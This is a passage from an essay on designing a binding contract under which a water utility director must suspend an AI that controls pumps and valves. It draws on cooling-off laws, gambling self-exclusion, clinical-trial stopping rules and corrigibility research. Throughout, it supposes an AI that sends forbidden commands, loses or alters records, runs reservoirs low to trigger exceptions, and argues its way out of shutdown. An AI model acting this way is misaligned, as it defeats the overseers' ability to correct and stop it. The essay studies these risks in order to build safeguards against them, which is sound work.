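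A trigger this strict will sometimes catch harmless acts. If it covered every slip, including a mislabelled log entry, the share of needless suspensions might rise from the 30 percent assumed earlier to 60 percent. With the other figures unchanged, binding would be the better choice only if the AI could talk her out of more than 13.5 percent of the suspensions the city needs, up from 3.9 percent. If the trigger covered only commands that cut off someone's water, the share of needless suspensions might fall to 10 percent and the threshold to 1 percent. But that version would have missed the valve, and in every case it missed, she would again be deciding under the AI's influence. A sensible compromise is to cover any forbidden command to a pump, a valve or an alarm. Alarms are included because an AI that can silence them can hide its commands to the pumps and valves.

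This trigger also misses harm the AI does with permitted commands, such as running the pumps within their limits but in a way that slowly wears them out. The contract still lets the director suspend the AI for that or any other reason, but in those cases she has to rely on her own judgement, with the weaker protections of writing it down first and limiting the conversation.

She then has to decide who establishes the facts. P's family can see his signs, but a command to a valve is visible only in records. If the AI keeps those records, it controls the trigger. The auditors should use logs that the equipment produces and the AI cannot alter. Two of them should sign the finding so that they can catch a mistake, such as confusing two valves, before the contract takes effect rather than while the director is arguing about it. They also need to check often, because an audit every six months could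 leave the AI in charge for months after a breach. Comparing a week's commands with a list is a small job.

If missing records don't count as meeting the trigger, the AI can avoid it by losing them. If they count immediately, a broken data link could cost the city £1 million. Allowing two days to recover them seems reasonable, though an AI determined to cause harm could do so in that time.

Like the patient's sister, people who work with a system every day may notice trouble before the official check detects it. An operator may have seen the valve move on Saturday, for example. Letting any operator suspend the AI under this contract on a hunch would be risky, but there is little harm in letting any of them call the auditors in early. Dutch law treats a relative's report roughly this way, as a reason for an inquiry and not as a finding.

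Before signing, the director can test the wording by giving the same ten past audits to an auditor, an operator and the engineer from the neighbouring utility, and asking each separately which ones would have set off the trigger. If they disagree about any of the audits, the wording is too loose to hold up against an AI that is trying to confuse them.

### Writing the instruction

The instruction needs the same care, since a contract can fail even after everyone agrees that the trigger has happened. "Suspend" could mean shutting the AI down or leaving it in control while someone approves its commands. If the AI proposes to stay in service under closer supervision, a tired director could call that a kind of suspension. She should write that the AI loses control of all equipment. It can keep its records, which the auditors will want.

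An instruction that nobody can carry out is worse than a modest one. In the Dutch interviews, the policy expert described drafting as partly a negotiation, in which the psychiatrist tells the patient which wishes the hospital could not fulfil. The operators should likewise tell the director which instructions they could not carry out. If running the pumps by hand takes six operators and only four work at weekends, the contract will fail on a Saturday however well she has written the trigger. She needs a fallback, like a patient who names a second drug in case the first is unavailable. The neighbouring utility might agree to lend her some operators.

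People also have to be able to find the contract. The woman who waited a week for her medication had a good directive, but the ward did not know about it. Paper copies in the control room and with the auditors would prevent this, and would give the operators something to point to if the director told them over the phone that the contract did not apply.

She adds a fourth clause:

> The trigger for suspension is a written finding, signed by two outside auditors, that the AI sent a pump, valve or alarm a command that was not on its written list of permissions at the time. The AI's reasons, the results, any later approval and my own opinion make no difference. The auditors will check every week, and sooner if any operator asks, using records that the equipment keeps and the AI cannot alter. If records are missing and nobody can recover them within two days, that counts as a finding. Suspending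 the AI means removing its control of all equipment and keeping its records. If we have too few operators, we will call in the ones the neighbouring utility has agreed to lend us. The control room and the auditors will each keep a paper copy of this commitment.

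## Setting a waiting period

Under the director's second clause, she suspends the AI, reads its case and then decides when it should return to service. The clause sets no minimum time for that decision. People who distrust a choice made under pressure often sleep on it, and since the 1960s consumer law has given some buyers time to think.

A waiting period can come after a commitment, as a right to cancel, or before it, as a delay during which no agreement can take effect. Suppose that in June the AI offers to stay in service under closer supervision. With a right to cancel, the director can accept at once and has three days to change her mind. With a delay, she can't accept until three days after hearing the offer.

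### Why few people cancel

Most cooling-off rules for buyers let them cancel a purchase after making it. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the American rules to fears about high-pressure selling, especially by door-to-door sellers whom people felt too polite to send away. A federal rule that took effect in 1974 gives buyers three days to cancel purchases made at home. The European Union's right of withdrawal, under a 2011 directive, lasts two weeks. Australians have ten days to cancel a purchase that began with an unsolicited visit or phone call, according to *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* (Harrison).

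In 1968 the US Congress nearly chose a wait before signing instead. The House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower pledged a home as security. House and Senate negotiators then moved the three days to after the signing, without giving a reason.

Buyers seem to make little use of these rights. In 2010 Sovern's assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Only 200 answered questions, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Among sellers who gave the notice without mentioning the right aloud, 53 percent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who did mention it. Even among sellers who mentioned it, only 14 percent put their cancellation rate at 5 percent or more. Sellers who agreed to talk may be more honest than the rest, and those who mention the right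 may differ in other ways from those who don't. But a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 American consumers, many of whom had bought something under the federal rule, found nobody who had used it to cancel.

One reason is that buyers often find out too late what is wrong. In the 1981 survey, about four in five received the item only after the three days were over. Another is that people become attached to what they have chosen. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people mugs and others chocolate bars, and about nine in ten refused to swap. In other experiments, people rated a racehorse more highly once they had predicted that it would win. The director is more like the people who made those predictions, because by the second day she will have told the operators that the AI is staying and explained why.

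A right to cancel can also help the seller. In Sovern's survey, 31 percent of the sellers who answered the question thought it made people more willing to buy. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) describes an Australian telecommunications company whose sales staff used the right as a "carrot" to get customers to sign. One customer in five cancelled, and after the company retrained its staff the rate fell to one in twenty. A dating agency said that about three clients a month tried to cancel, but that only one in three did so after staff talked to them.

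The AI's offer in June to stay in service under supervision works in the same way. It gives the director nothing new, because it sounds safe only in that she could still suspend the AI on Thursday, which she could do anyway. If she accepted, she would have to have the same argument with the same AI on Thursday.

A right to cancel may be valuable even if few buyers use it. Sovern told Marketplace, in *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, that sellers may be offering better deals because of the rule, leaving fewer buyers who want to back out. In his 2014 article, he had found it implausible that the rules worked so well, since dishonest sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. His survey can't settle the question, because cancellations would be rare whether the rule led sellers to offer better deals or had no effect.

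The Victorian study is also more encouraging than the American ones. In a telephone survey of 1,500 people, 8 percent had used a right to cancel in the past two years, or nearly one in five of those who had made a purchase with that right. Most of them had cancelled gas or electricity contracts. One woman rang her old supplier, which beat the new offer, so she cancelled the new contract. People may use the right more when someone else gives them the other side of the argument. The director would have no rival supplier to call, but an engineer who had read the logs could give the other side.

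### Waiting before the act

In an online survey of 759 consumers, Harrison and a colleague at Australia's Deakin University tested an alternative to the right to cancel. Participants with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the other option better. Harrison therefore proposes an opt-in rule, under which a contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it between 24 and 48 hours after signing. The same tendency to do nothing would then protect the buyer.

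About 30 percent of participants responded only when the seller contacted them to ask if they still wanted to opt in. Harrison concludes that the rule would work best if sellers could not contact buyers during the wait. An online survey is weak evidence about real purchases, but the dating agency's success in persuading clients to change their minds supports his conclusion.

Retirement villages in Victoria have both kinds of protection. When Consumer Affairs Victoria published its study, the law required future residents to have the documents for at least 21 days before signing, and then gave them three days to cancel. The operators interviewed for the study had never known anyone to cancel in those three days. People with doubts left before signing. Builders said that customers typically took 12 to 15 weeks to get from the first consultation to a contract, and that 20 to 25 percent dropped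 out along the way. Some probably dropped out because of the price rather than second thoughts, and these are the impressions of only a few traders, but people do seem to find it easier not to sign than to cancel.

The best-known evidence for waiting periods comes from handgun sales. Some American states make buyers wait before they can collect a handgun, so that nobody can buy one in a rage and use it the same evening. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states as they introduced or dropped these rules and found that the waits reduced gun homicides.

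This kind of wait has two advantages. The buyer does not have the gun in the meantime, and an impulse to shoot someone may pass within days. The director can get the first advantage by taking the pumps away from the AI while she thinks. But she may not get the second, because in June she will have heard what seem to be good reasons, and those may not wear off as a rage would.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

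Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults about political issues before and after a conversation with GPT-4o, and again a month later. By then, 36 percent of the persuasive effect remained for one conversation and 42 percent for another.

The experiments comparing AI systems with debaters and canvassers had a longer follow-up. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had been asked to donate to Save the Children received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and by then neither the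 AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up.

They had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human persuaders'. Opinions formed without much scrutiny tend not to last, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left little time for scrutiny. But the AI's effect faded proportionally no more than the humans' did.

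A much smaller study found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments did not fade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and among the 47 people who came back after about two weeks it was 6.8. But the overall effect on how severely participants would punish the acts had disappeared by then.

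That result needs some caution because the chatbot nearly always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people give them a second time, even if no one has argued with them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Their comparison scenarios alone could not have revealed the effect, because ratings of those scenarios already averaged close to the middle.

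The three studies used different models, topics and measures, so their results can't be plotted on a single curve. All three also followed people after the researchers' AI had stopped trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work, but the director would be having such conversations if the AI stayed in service and she talked to it every day.

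### What a wait does to the decision

Even so, the figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the AI has a 40 percent chance of talking the director out of a suspension the city needs, and a 90 percent chance of talking her out of a needless one. She hears its case, waits, and then decides based on how convinced she still is. If both chances fade at the rates in the two political studies, and the wait does no harm, the results are as follows.

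| Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left | Chance that she wrongly drops a needed suspension | Average cost of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | £2.83 million |
| One month | about 39% | 16% | £1.29 million |
| Ten months | about 15% | 6% | £0.67 million |

Even after ten months, the chance of a wrong decision is above the 3.9 percent at which binding became the better choice. The margin is uncertain, because the chance would be only about 1 percent at the lower end of the confidence interval for the ten-month effect. But the plan would still fail in that case, because good persuasion would have faded too, which lowers the threshold.

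Binding costs £0.3 million on average. As the waiting period gets longer, the cost of listening to the AI falls towards that figure but never below it, because the director forgets good arguments as well as bad ones. If she waited until nothing the AI had told her made any difference, she would be back at her April decision, which the contract would have given her on the first day.

How much of an average shift in opinion lasts is also only a stand-in for the chance that someone decides differently. The director might, for example, rate the case for suspension from 0 to 100 and suspend if her rating is above 50. If the AI moves her from 60 to 40 and she keeps two-fifths of the shift, she ends up at 52 and still suspends. If it moves her from 55 to 10 and she keeps the same fraction, she ends up at 37 and does not suspend. Her actual chance of a wrong decision after a month could therefore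 be well above or below 16 percent.

A waiting period is more useful if someone spends it checking the AI's claims. Unlike forgetting, checking could reduce the AI's chance of misleading her more than its chance of correcting her.

### Who has the pumps in the meantime

Lawmakers have to decide who keeps the goods during a cooling-off period. Consumer Affairs Victoria notes that some purchases are hard to reverse after delivery. For instance, a borrower who has already spent a loan may have no practical way to cancel it. One remedy suggested in Europe was to withhold the money until the period ended.

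If the AI keeps running the pumps while the director thinks, she is already exposed to the loss that the wait is meant to prevent. If the £10 million loss from a missed suspension builds up evenly over ten weeks, and 70 percent of suspensions are necessary, each week of waiting costs £0.7 million on average. Three days cost £0.3 million, as much as binding costs in total, and she would still have to decide. The damage might also come much faster. An AI that expects to lose control on Thursday has a reason to act before then, and it can keep trying to persuade her in the meantime.

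So she should suspend the AI first and hear its case afterwards, as her second clause already requires. The wait then delays the AI's return rather than its removal, which matters far more than whether the wait lasts two days or ten.

A waiting period still needs a specific length, and lawmakers offer little guidance on choosing one. Sovern told Marketplace that they "just kind of pick dates". Consumer Affairs Victoria suggests matching the length to the problem. A buyer who gave in to pressure needs only enough time to get away from the seller, while a buyer who lacked information needs enough time to collect it.

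The director's problem is mostly the second kind, so she can base the length of the wait on how long the checks take. Ringing the hospital takes minutes. An engineer can inspect the valve in a morning, and someone who did not write the audit may need a day to go through the equipment's logs. Two days should be enough to check all three claims. The operators can keep the reservoirs full without help for about that long, so a much longer wait would depend on the operators the neighbouring utility has agreed to lend.

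During those two days, the AI should not be able to contact her or anyone else about its return. If a check raises a question that only the AI can answer, someone other than the director can send it the question in writing and pass on the answer with any supporting evidence. She should also adopt Harrison's opt-in rule, so that the AI goes back into service only if she decides it should. If she is ill, busy or undecided, it stays off.

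The wait in her fourth clause fails this test because the AI runs the pumps during the two days allowed for recovering missing records. She keeps the two days, but an operator will now have to approve each command before the AI makes any change. The operator might approve something harmful, but this is still better than having nobody check the commands while the records are missing.

### When waiting is the harm

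The most obvious emergency is one that the AI is causing. If an operator sees it draining a reservoir on a Saturday night, the city can't wait for two auditors to sign a finding. The director is already allowed to suspend the AI without a finding, but she should state this in the contract so that nobody hesitates. A false alarm would cost up to £1 million, and she could reinstate the AI once someone had explained what it was doing.

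The harder case is an emergency that the AI could help with. A main bursts on the first day of the suspension, or half the operators fall ill, and the water level starts to drop. Keeping the AI out of service for the full two days could then leave the hospital without water, which is the harm the AI warned her about in June.

She needs an exception for this, but exceptions tend to be used more widely than intended. An American model law of 1970, which Sovern cites, would have given most buyers three days to cancel unless they had asked for goods or services "without delay in an emergency". This exception seems reasonable for a leaking roof, but a seller who can persuade someone to buy a roof may also persuade them that it is urgent. In Victoria, used-car buyers could give up their right to cancel if they wanted the car straight away, and at some dealers 30 to 40 percent did. Most of these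 buyers first heard that they were giving up a right when they arrived to collect the car, and they signed because they wanted to drive it home.

If the director's exception applied whenever she thought there was an emergency, the AI could use the heatwave to get back into service within the hour. She again has to tie the exception to a fact someone can check. She chooses a reservoir falling below a marked level, on a gauge the AI cannot alter. The operators have to set the mark high enough to leave time to refill the reservoir.

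Even then, the AI needs only some of its permissions back. It can run the pumps that fill that reservoir, with an operator approving each command, until the water is above the mark again. An AI that expects to be suspended could also let the reservoirs run low beforehand, so that the exception would soon apply. The director can guard against this by writing a minimum level into the AI's permissions, so that any pump command that takes a reservoir below that level counts towards the trigger.

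Some emergencies involve orders that the contract does not cover. If the AI reports contamination and urges her to close the main that feeds the city, she would like someone else to test the water first. But if the report is true, people will be drinking contaminated water while the laboratory works. She can look for a quick step that is easily reversed, such as telling residents not to drink from the tap until the results arrive. If her only choices are to close the main now or leave it open, a waiting period will not help, and she will have to decide with what she knows.

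She adds a fifth clause:

> I will not take time to think before suspending the AI, and I may suspend it without a finding if it seems to be doing harm. After I read its case, it will stay suspended for at least two days while other people check its claims. In that time it may answer their written questions, but may not contact me or anyone else about its return. If the checks are unfinished or I have not decided, it stays suspended. The one exception is when a reservoir falls below the level the operators have marked and they cannot refill it by hand. The AI may then run the pumps for that reservoir, with an operator approving every command, until the water is back above the mark. If the auditors are waiting for missing records, an operator must approve every change the AI makes.

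## Choosing who enforces the commitment

The director is still the only person who carries out her contract. Even if the auditors sign their finding and the control room keeps its paper copy, a director whom the AI has convinced can tell the operators to leave it running, and they will probably obey. She needs an enforcer who will suspend the AI even when she objects.

### What an enforcer needs

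Besides having wax in their ears and orders for what to do if he begged, Odysseus's crew had two advantages as enforcers. They controlled the rope and the oars, so they could act without his help, and they had nothing to gain by untying him. An enforcer's stake in the outcome is easy to overlook, but it can weaken enforcement. Eurylochus, who helped tighten the ropes, later turned against the crew's oath to spare the cattle of Helios when keeping it meant going hungry.

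The director can check each candidate against the same four points. The engineer from the neighbouring utility has no stake in the AI and never hears from it, but she is miles from the switch. The AI's supplier could cut it off remotely in seconds, but would be admitting to its other customers that its product had failed. The director's deputy could also cut it off, but he reads the same reports as the director and would hear her explain why the AI is right.

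The deputy is a weaker safeguard than he seems, because he would hear only arguments that had already convinced one competent person. On the figures used for the waiting period, listening to the AI and deciding at once costs £2.83 million on average, while a contract that always holds costs £0.3 million. If the deputy gives way in one in ten of the cases where she asks him to, the contract costs about £0.55 million, and if he gives way in half of them, it costs about £1.57 million. If he is convinced by everything that convinces her, he adds no protection.

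The enforcer needs clear orders because the rest of his job is to do what the director says. Without them, he will take her objection as a new instruction, and a conscientious employee may do so more readily than a careless one.

### Gambling self-exclusion

Gamblers in many countries can ask casinos and betting sites to turn them away. In its simplest form, this is a Ulysses contract with a badly chosen enforcer, because the business earns money by breaking it. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that breaches are common and that venue staff appear to overlook them. In one scheme covering several venues, about a third of participants gambled at a venue they had asked to turn them away. Those who complied did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught.

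Sweden has moved most of the responsibility for gambling self-exclusion from businesses to the government. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) describes Spelpaus, a national register that a government authority has run since 2019. Gamblers sign up with the authority, so they don't have to visit a gambling company's website. Every licensed site checks the register whenever someone tries to log in, and the state-owned casinos refuse entry to anyone on it.

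The gambler chooses to be excluded for one, three or six months, or for an unlimited period that they can end after twelve months. They can extend a period already running but cannot cancel it, according to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*. In September 2022, close to 80,000 people were on the register, and two-thirds had chosen the unlimited period. When an excluded gambler tries to use a betting site, the log-in fails, so there is no employee to plead with for one last bet.

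People still get round Spelpaus. Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had used Spelpaus, 65 had gambled while excluded, or 49 percent of those who answered the question. A 2020 survey put the figure at 38 percent, but it covered only people who gambled online fairly often, so the difference doesn't show that breaches have become more common. People most often breached their exclusion at online casinos, and Håkansson and Komzia point to foreign sites, which don't check the register. Some people had bought lottery tickets or played in restaurant casinos, some of which the register doesn't cover either. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* also lists limited coverage and foreign operators among the reasons such schemes are often easy to get round.

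The 49 percent is a poor measure of how often the register fails, because a single lottery ticket counts as a breach and the survey cannot show how much these people would have gambled without the register. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss study with a control group, found that excluded gamblers gambled less often, for less time and with less money, and that the improvement was still there twelve months later. Comparing the Swedish figure with the one-third in the venue scheme does not show whether software enforces better than staff, because the Swedish figure counts gambling anywhere and the one-third counts only gambling at the venues people had named.

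Like a gambler who turns to a foreign betting site, the director could get back to the AI by a route her enforcer does not control. She could ask the supplier to reconnect it remotely. She could also leave it disconnected and have the operators type in the settings it recommends, which would put it back in charge of the pumps without breaking the letter of her fourth clause. The suspension therefore has to cut every connection, and the operators must not take settings from the AI during the suspension.

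She can also copy the rule that a gambler may extend an exclusion but not cancel it. In interviews for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, Spelpaus users reported major benefits but wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once the exclusion ended. Her fifth clause already includes such an obstacle, since the AI stays off until she decides otherwise.

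### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A log-in check has no judgement. Clinical trials rely on enforcers who do, and protect them by controlling what everyone else gets to see.

Suppose that researchers are testing a drug that does nothing. If they analyse the results once, at the end, and use the customary 5 percent significance level, they have a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it works. Now suppose they analyse the results five times, at equal intervals, and stop the first time the drug seems to work. Five separate trials would give them a false alarm with probability

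$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

Each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree and the true figure is lower, about 14 percent. That is still nearly three times the risk the researchers think they are taking. With ten looks it is about 19 percent, and if they could keep looking forever, they would be certain to find an effect.

Researchers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. For example, testing at about 1.6 percent on each of five looks brings the overall risk back to 5 percent. Another common rule is extremely strict at the first look and relaxes almost to the usual level by the last. Researchers choose the rule before they see any data, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the answer they want.

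The director's enforcer faces something similar if she can keep calling him. If each call had a 5 percent chance of wearing him down, five calls in an evening would have up to a 23 percent chance, and somewhat less if she repeats herself. The simplest protection is for him to treat every call the same way, as something to write in the log.

In many large drug trials, a monitoring committee reviews the early results. It usually consists of doctors and at least one statistician with no financial interest in the drug. A statistician from outside the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) prepares the committee's reports. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session about matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee compares the patients who got the drug with those who did not. The sponsor normally hears only whether the committee recommends continuing,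 changing or stopping the trial. The doctors treating the patients don't see the comparison either, because a doctor who knew that the drug seemed to be working better might stop assigning patients to anything else.

The committee's stopping rules are usually guidelines, because a rule typically covers only one main outcome. A drug may meet the rule for heart attacks while strokes are increasing, or another trial may have just reported an unexpected danger. So the committee uses its judgement and advises the sponsor, who generally makes the final decision.

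Having the committee only advise makes sense when the person making the final decision has not seen the tempting evidence. In June, the director would make that decision right after an hour with the AI, and the AI could argue against a recommendation to suspend. She can choose an enforcer who is separate from her, as the committee is from the sponsor, but that enforcer needs the power to act, not only to advise.

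### Asking the AI to hold her to it

The easiest enforcer to arrange would be the AI itself. Suppose that on Monday the director tells it to hand the pumps over to the operators on Friday, and adds, "ignore me if I cancel this." On Tuesday she cancels the handover. It is unclear which order the AI should follow.

The question belongs to research on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to be corrected. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AIs whose overriding goal is "empowering designated human principals to guide, correct, and control them". Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such an AI should follow today's order when it contradicts yesterday's, but he lists the reason why as an open question.

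The essay *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* tries to answer him. In its example, someone tells an AI on Monday to buy apples every week and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. An AI that kept buying apples because Monday's order came first could never be corrected. Weighing all orders equally would be little better, because after 364 daily orders for apples, the person would have to ask for oranges 365 times before the AI switched.

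The case for obeying Tuesday's cancellation is that an AI that may set aside a present order because of an old one is harder to correct. It also gains a good deal of discretion, because it has to decide which old orders still count and whether they cover what has just happened. If the director's AI were trying to stay in service, it could search a year of her messages for a sentence that seemed to permit this.

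But on Monday she foresaw that she might cancel, and told the AI to refuse if she did. If it obeys the cancellation anyway, it disobeys the only order she gave about cancellations, and she can never use it to bind herself. The AI may also have caused the cancellation. If it spent Monday night persuading her to cancel, obeying her on Tuesday produces the outcome it argued for.

The usual reasons for preferring the later order are also weaker than they seem. People learn more as time passes, but Harms points out that they also forget. He tentatively concludes that an AI can give weight to earlier orders, or delay responding to new ones, and still be corrigible, as long as it eventually obeys the later order. A delay of two days would presumably be acceptable, but not one of billions of years. Harms leaves open whether an order can bind an AI to ignore all later ones, though he leans towards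 thinking that a corrigible AI should ultimately obey even an order that makes it less corrigible, which would favour Monday.

Harms gives an example in which, on Monday, he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring that about. He argues that a corrigible AI should ignore the wish and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. By the same reasoning, the director's hope of staying firm doesn't permit the AI to try to strengthen her resolve. But this reasoning doesn't settle which of her two orders the AI should follow, because both are instructions.

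Letting the AI work out which order reflects what she really wants is risky. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, then does the opposite of what the user asks because it has worked out what the user would truly prefer. As long as it is right about the user's preferences, it shuts down whenever it should. But if the user comes to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot leaves them worse off than if it had shut down, and they have no way to make it stop.

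### Why orders to stop are different

Carey and Everitt define a stricter standard, which they call shutdown instructability. Let $H=0$ mean that the human asks the AI to shut down, $S=0$ that it does shut down, and $U$ how well things go for the human, with zero as the neutral level. The AI has to meet three conditions. The first is obedience:

$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1.$$

The "do" means that the AI must shut down if the request is made under any circumstances, including ones in which this human would not normally make it. The second condition is that the AI keeps the human vigilant. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to do worse by letting the AI continue. An AI that hides its mistakes or frightens people out of stopping it fails here. The third is caution:

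$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0,$$

where $U_{S=0}$ is how things would go if the AI shut down. Without this condition, an AI could obey every request and never receive one, because it had made itself indispensable. The operators' lack of practice had brought the director's AI close to that by June, and her quarterly drills are partly a way of restoring the third condition.

An AI that meets all three conditions leaves the human no worse off than neutral on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the AI to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the AI had always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping is no worse than neutral on average.

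The definition is lopsided in a way that helps the director. It requires the AI to stop when someone asks, but never to continue when someone asks, and it allows a vigilant human to request shutdown more often than necessary. Carey and Everitt model a single request, so applying the definition to two orders on different days goes a step beyond their paper. But if any order to stop is enough, most of the conflict between Monday and Tuesday disappears:

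| Monday's order | Tuesday's order | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on Friday, even if I cancel | Keep running | Stop on Friday |
| Keep running, even if I cancel | Stop | Stop |

In the first row, the AI follows Monday's order, and the worst result is a needless suspension. In the second, it follows Tuesday's, because an old order should not protect it from being stopped. The director can therefore add ways to stop the AI but cannot remove any. Under Carey and Everitt's test, people are still in control if they would do at least as well as under shutdown, even if their wishes changed. An AI that has already stopped passes automatically, and it cannot resist what the director does next, including having someone switch it back on.

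Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes an AI that puts deference to humans and keeping its off-switch usable ahead of its task. That order of priorities is sensible, but it doesn't determine which of the director's two instructions the AI should defer to.

The rule about stopping assumes that stopping is safe, but Carey and Everitt warn that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may not be. The director's list of operations that are dangerous to interrupt covers the same risk. The order must also not let the AI choose when to stop. If it could stop whenever it judged that some condition from Monday had been met, it could stop running the pumps during a heatwave and cite her own words as justification. Tying the stop to a date or a signed finding avoids that.

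A bigger weakness is that the AI would be enforcing a contract the director is writing because she doubts the AI. An AI that has just sent a forbidden command to a valve may also ignore Monday's order to stop, or find a reason why it doesn't apply. A standing order to stop is easy to give, but she shouldn't rely on it.

### A second AI as enforcer

She could have a different AI monitor the first one and cut it off after a finding. The second AI would be available at any hour, would have no job to lose, and could refuse her without discomfort. Whether it would be any harder to persuade depends on how separate it is from the first AI.

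The second AI should not read anything the pump AI writes, including comments in the logs, because those could contain arguments that would work on the director. It should not be the same model as the pump AI or a close relative. Two copies are likely to find the same arguments convincing, so the pump AI could test its case on itself first. The second AI should also come from a different supplier, because a shared supplier would have a stake in the pump AI's reputation. It should run on machines that the pump AI cannot reach.

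The enforcer also has to be independent of the director, who could otherwise rewrite its instructions on Tuesday evening. Someone else must then be able to correct it, which raises the same question about that person's old and new orders. If the enforcer can only stop the pump AI and never restart it, that at least limits the damage it can do when it is faulty.

This leaves little for a second AI to do. The trigger is a paper with two signatures, and the instruction is to cut a connection. Neither requires intelligence, and any AI is more open to persuasion than a mechanical lock. A second AI might still help by checking the week's commands against the list of permissions every hour, so that the auditors learn of a mismatch on Saturday instead of the following Friday. It could call the auditors in, as any operator can, but it could not make the finding itself.

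### Who holds the switch and who holds the key

None of the people around the director meets all four requirements, so she divides the job. Someone on site has to be able to stop the AI quickly at any hour. Restarting it can wait and should require someone more distant.

She chooses the supervisor on duty in the control room to stop the AI, because one is always there and can turn a switch that disconnects it from all the equipment. He is not ideal in other respects, since he reads the AI's reports every day and a suspension means a hard week for him and his staff. But he doesn't have to decide whether to stop the AI. When the auditors deliver a signed finding, in person and not through any system the AI runs, he lets the AI finish any listed operation within its time limit and then turns the switch.

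The night-shift supervisor also reports to the director, who could retaliate against him. She should ask the board to promise in writing, in advance, that nobody will be punished for following the contract. Outside evaluators or the law may hold a company to a public pledge, but a supervisor needs to know that he will keep his job. His instructions for when she objects should fit on a card by the telephone. He tells her that she has already ordered him to go ahead with the suspension, declines to discuss it, and writes down the time of the call. This also protects against an AI that can imitate her voice, because no call from her, real or fake, can cancel the suspension.

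She and the supervisors can practise this on one of the quarterly days when the operators run the pumps by hand. She can ring the control room and order the supervisor to reconnect the AI, as forcefully as she can, and the supervisor can practise refusing. Refusing the boss is awkward the first time, so it would be better to do it first in a drill than in June.

After a finding, the switch locks in the off position and the auditors keep the key. Before releasing it, they check only that the two days have passed, that the checks on the AI's claims are finished and that she has asked in writing. She still decides whether the AI deserves to return. She considered giving the key to the neighbouring utility's engineer, but that utility will be lending operators and has a reason to want them back. The auditors have a milder conflict of interest because they may be slow to admit that a finding was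 wrong, but the short list of conditions gives them little room to act on it.

The reservoir emergency needs an exception, because a city running out of water can't wait for an auditor to bring a key. A spare key stays in a sealed box in the control room. Anyone, including the director, could break the seal, but that would leave evidence, and the auditors will check the box on every visit.

With these arrangements, the June conversation goes differently. If the AI persuades the director before the finding reaches the control room, she rings the supervisor and tells him about the hospital, the heatwave and the fourteen months. He reads her the card. She may be furious, and she may be right, but the operators are running the pumps by the end of the evening.

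She adds a sixth clause:

> The supervisor on duty will suspend the AI when the auditors deliver a signed finding. If I call to object, the supervisor will go ahead without discussing it with me and will log the call. The board has agreed that nobody will be punished for this. Once the AI is suspended, the switch will lock, and the auditors will keep the key until I have asked for it in writing, the two days have passed and the checks are finished. The sealed spare key is only for the reservoir emergency. During the suspension, nobody will reconnect the AI by another route or use settings it recommends. If I order the AI stopped, that order stands even if I later cancel it, and no earlier order of mine can keep the AI running.

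## When the principal is an organisation

The director's contract binds only her, but the AI works for the utility. If she leaves, her successor can discard the contract on his first day because he never signed it, and the board can overrule either of them. Most principals of powerful AI systems are companies or states, whose commitments often outlast the people who make them, so the people who later have to comply may never have signed.

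### Binding oneself and binding others

In 1979 Elster thought a nation could use a constitution as Ulysses used the mast, to restrict in a calm moment what it could do in a heated one. He largely took this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found this too sweeping, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He also pointed out that a person can ask someone else to enforce a commitment, whereas a society has almost nobody outside it who could do so.

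The US Constitution, for example, barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to that clause before then. The delegates who wanted this protection were worried about later majorities rather than their own weakness. The enslaved people it harmed had no say.

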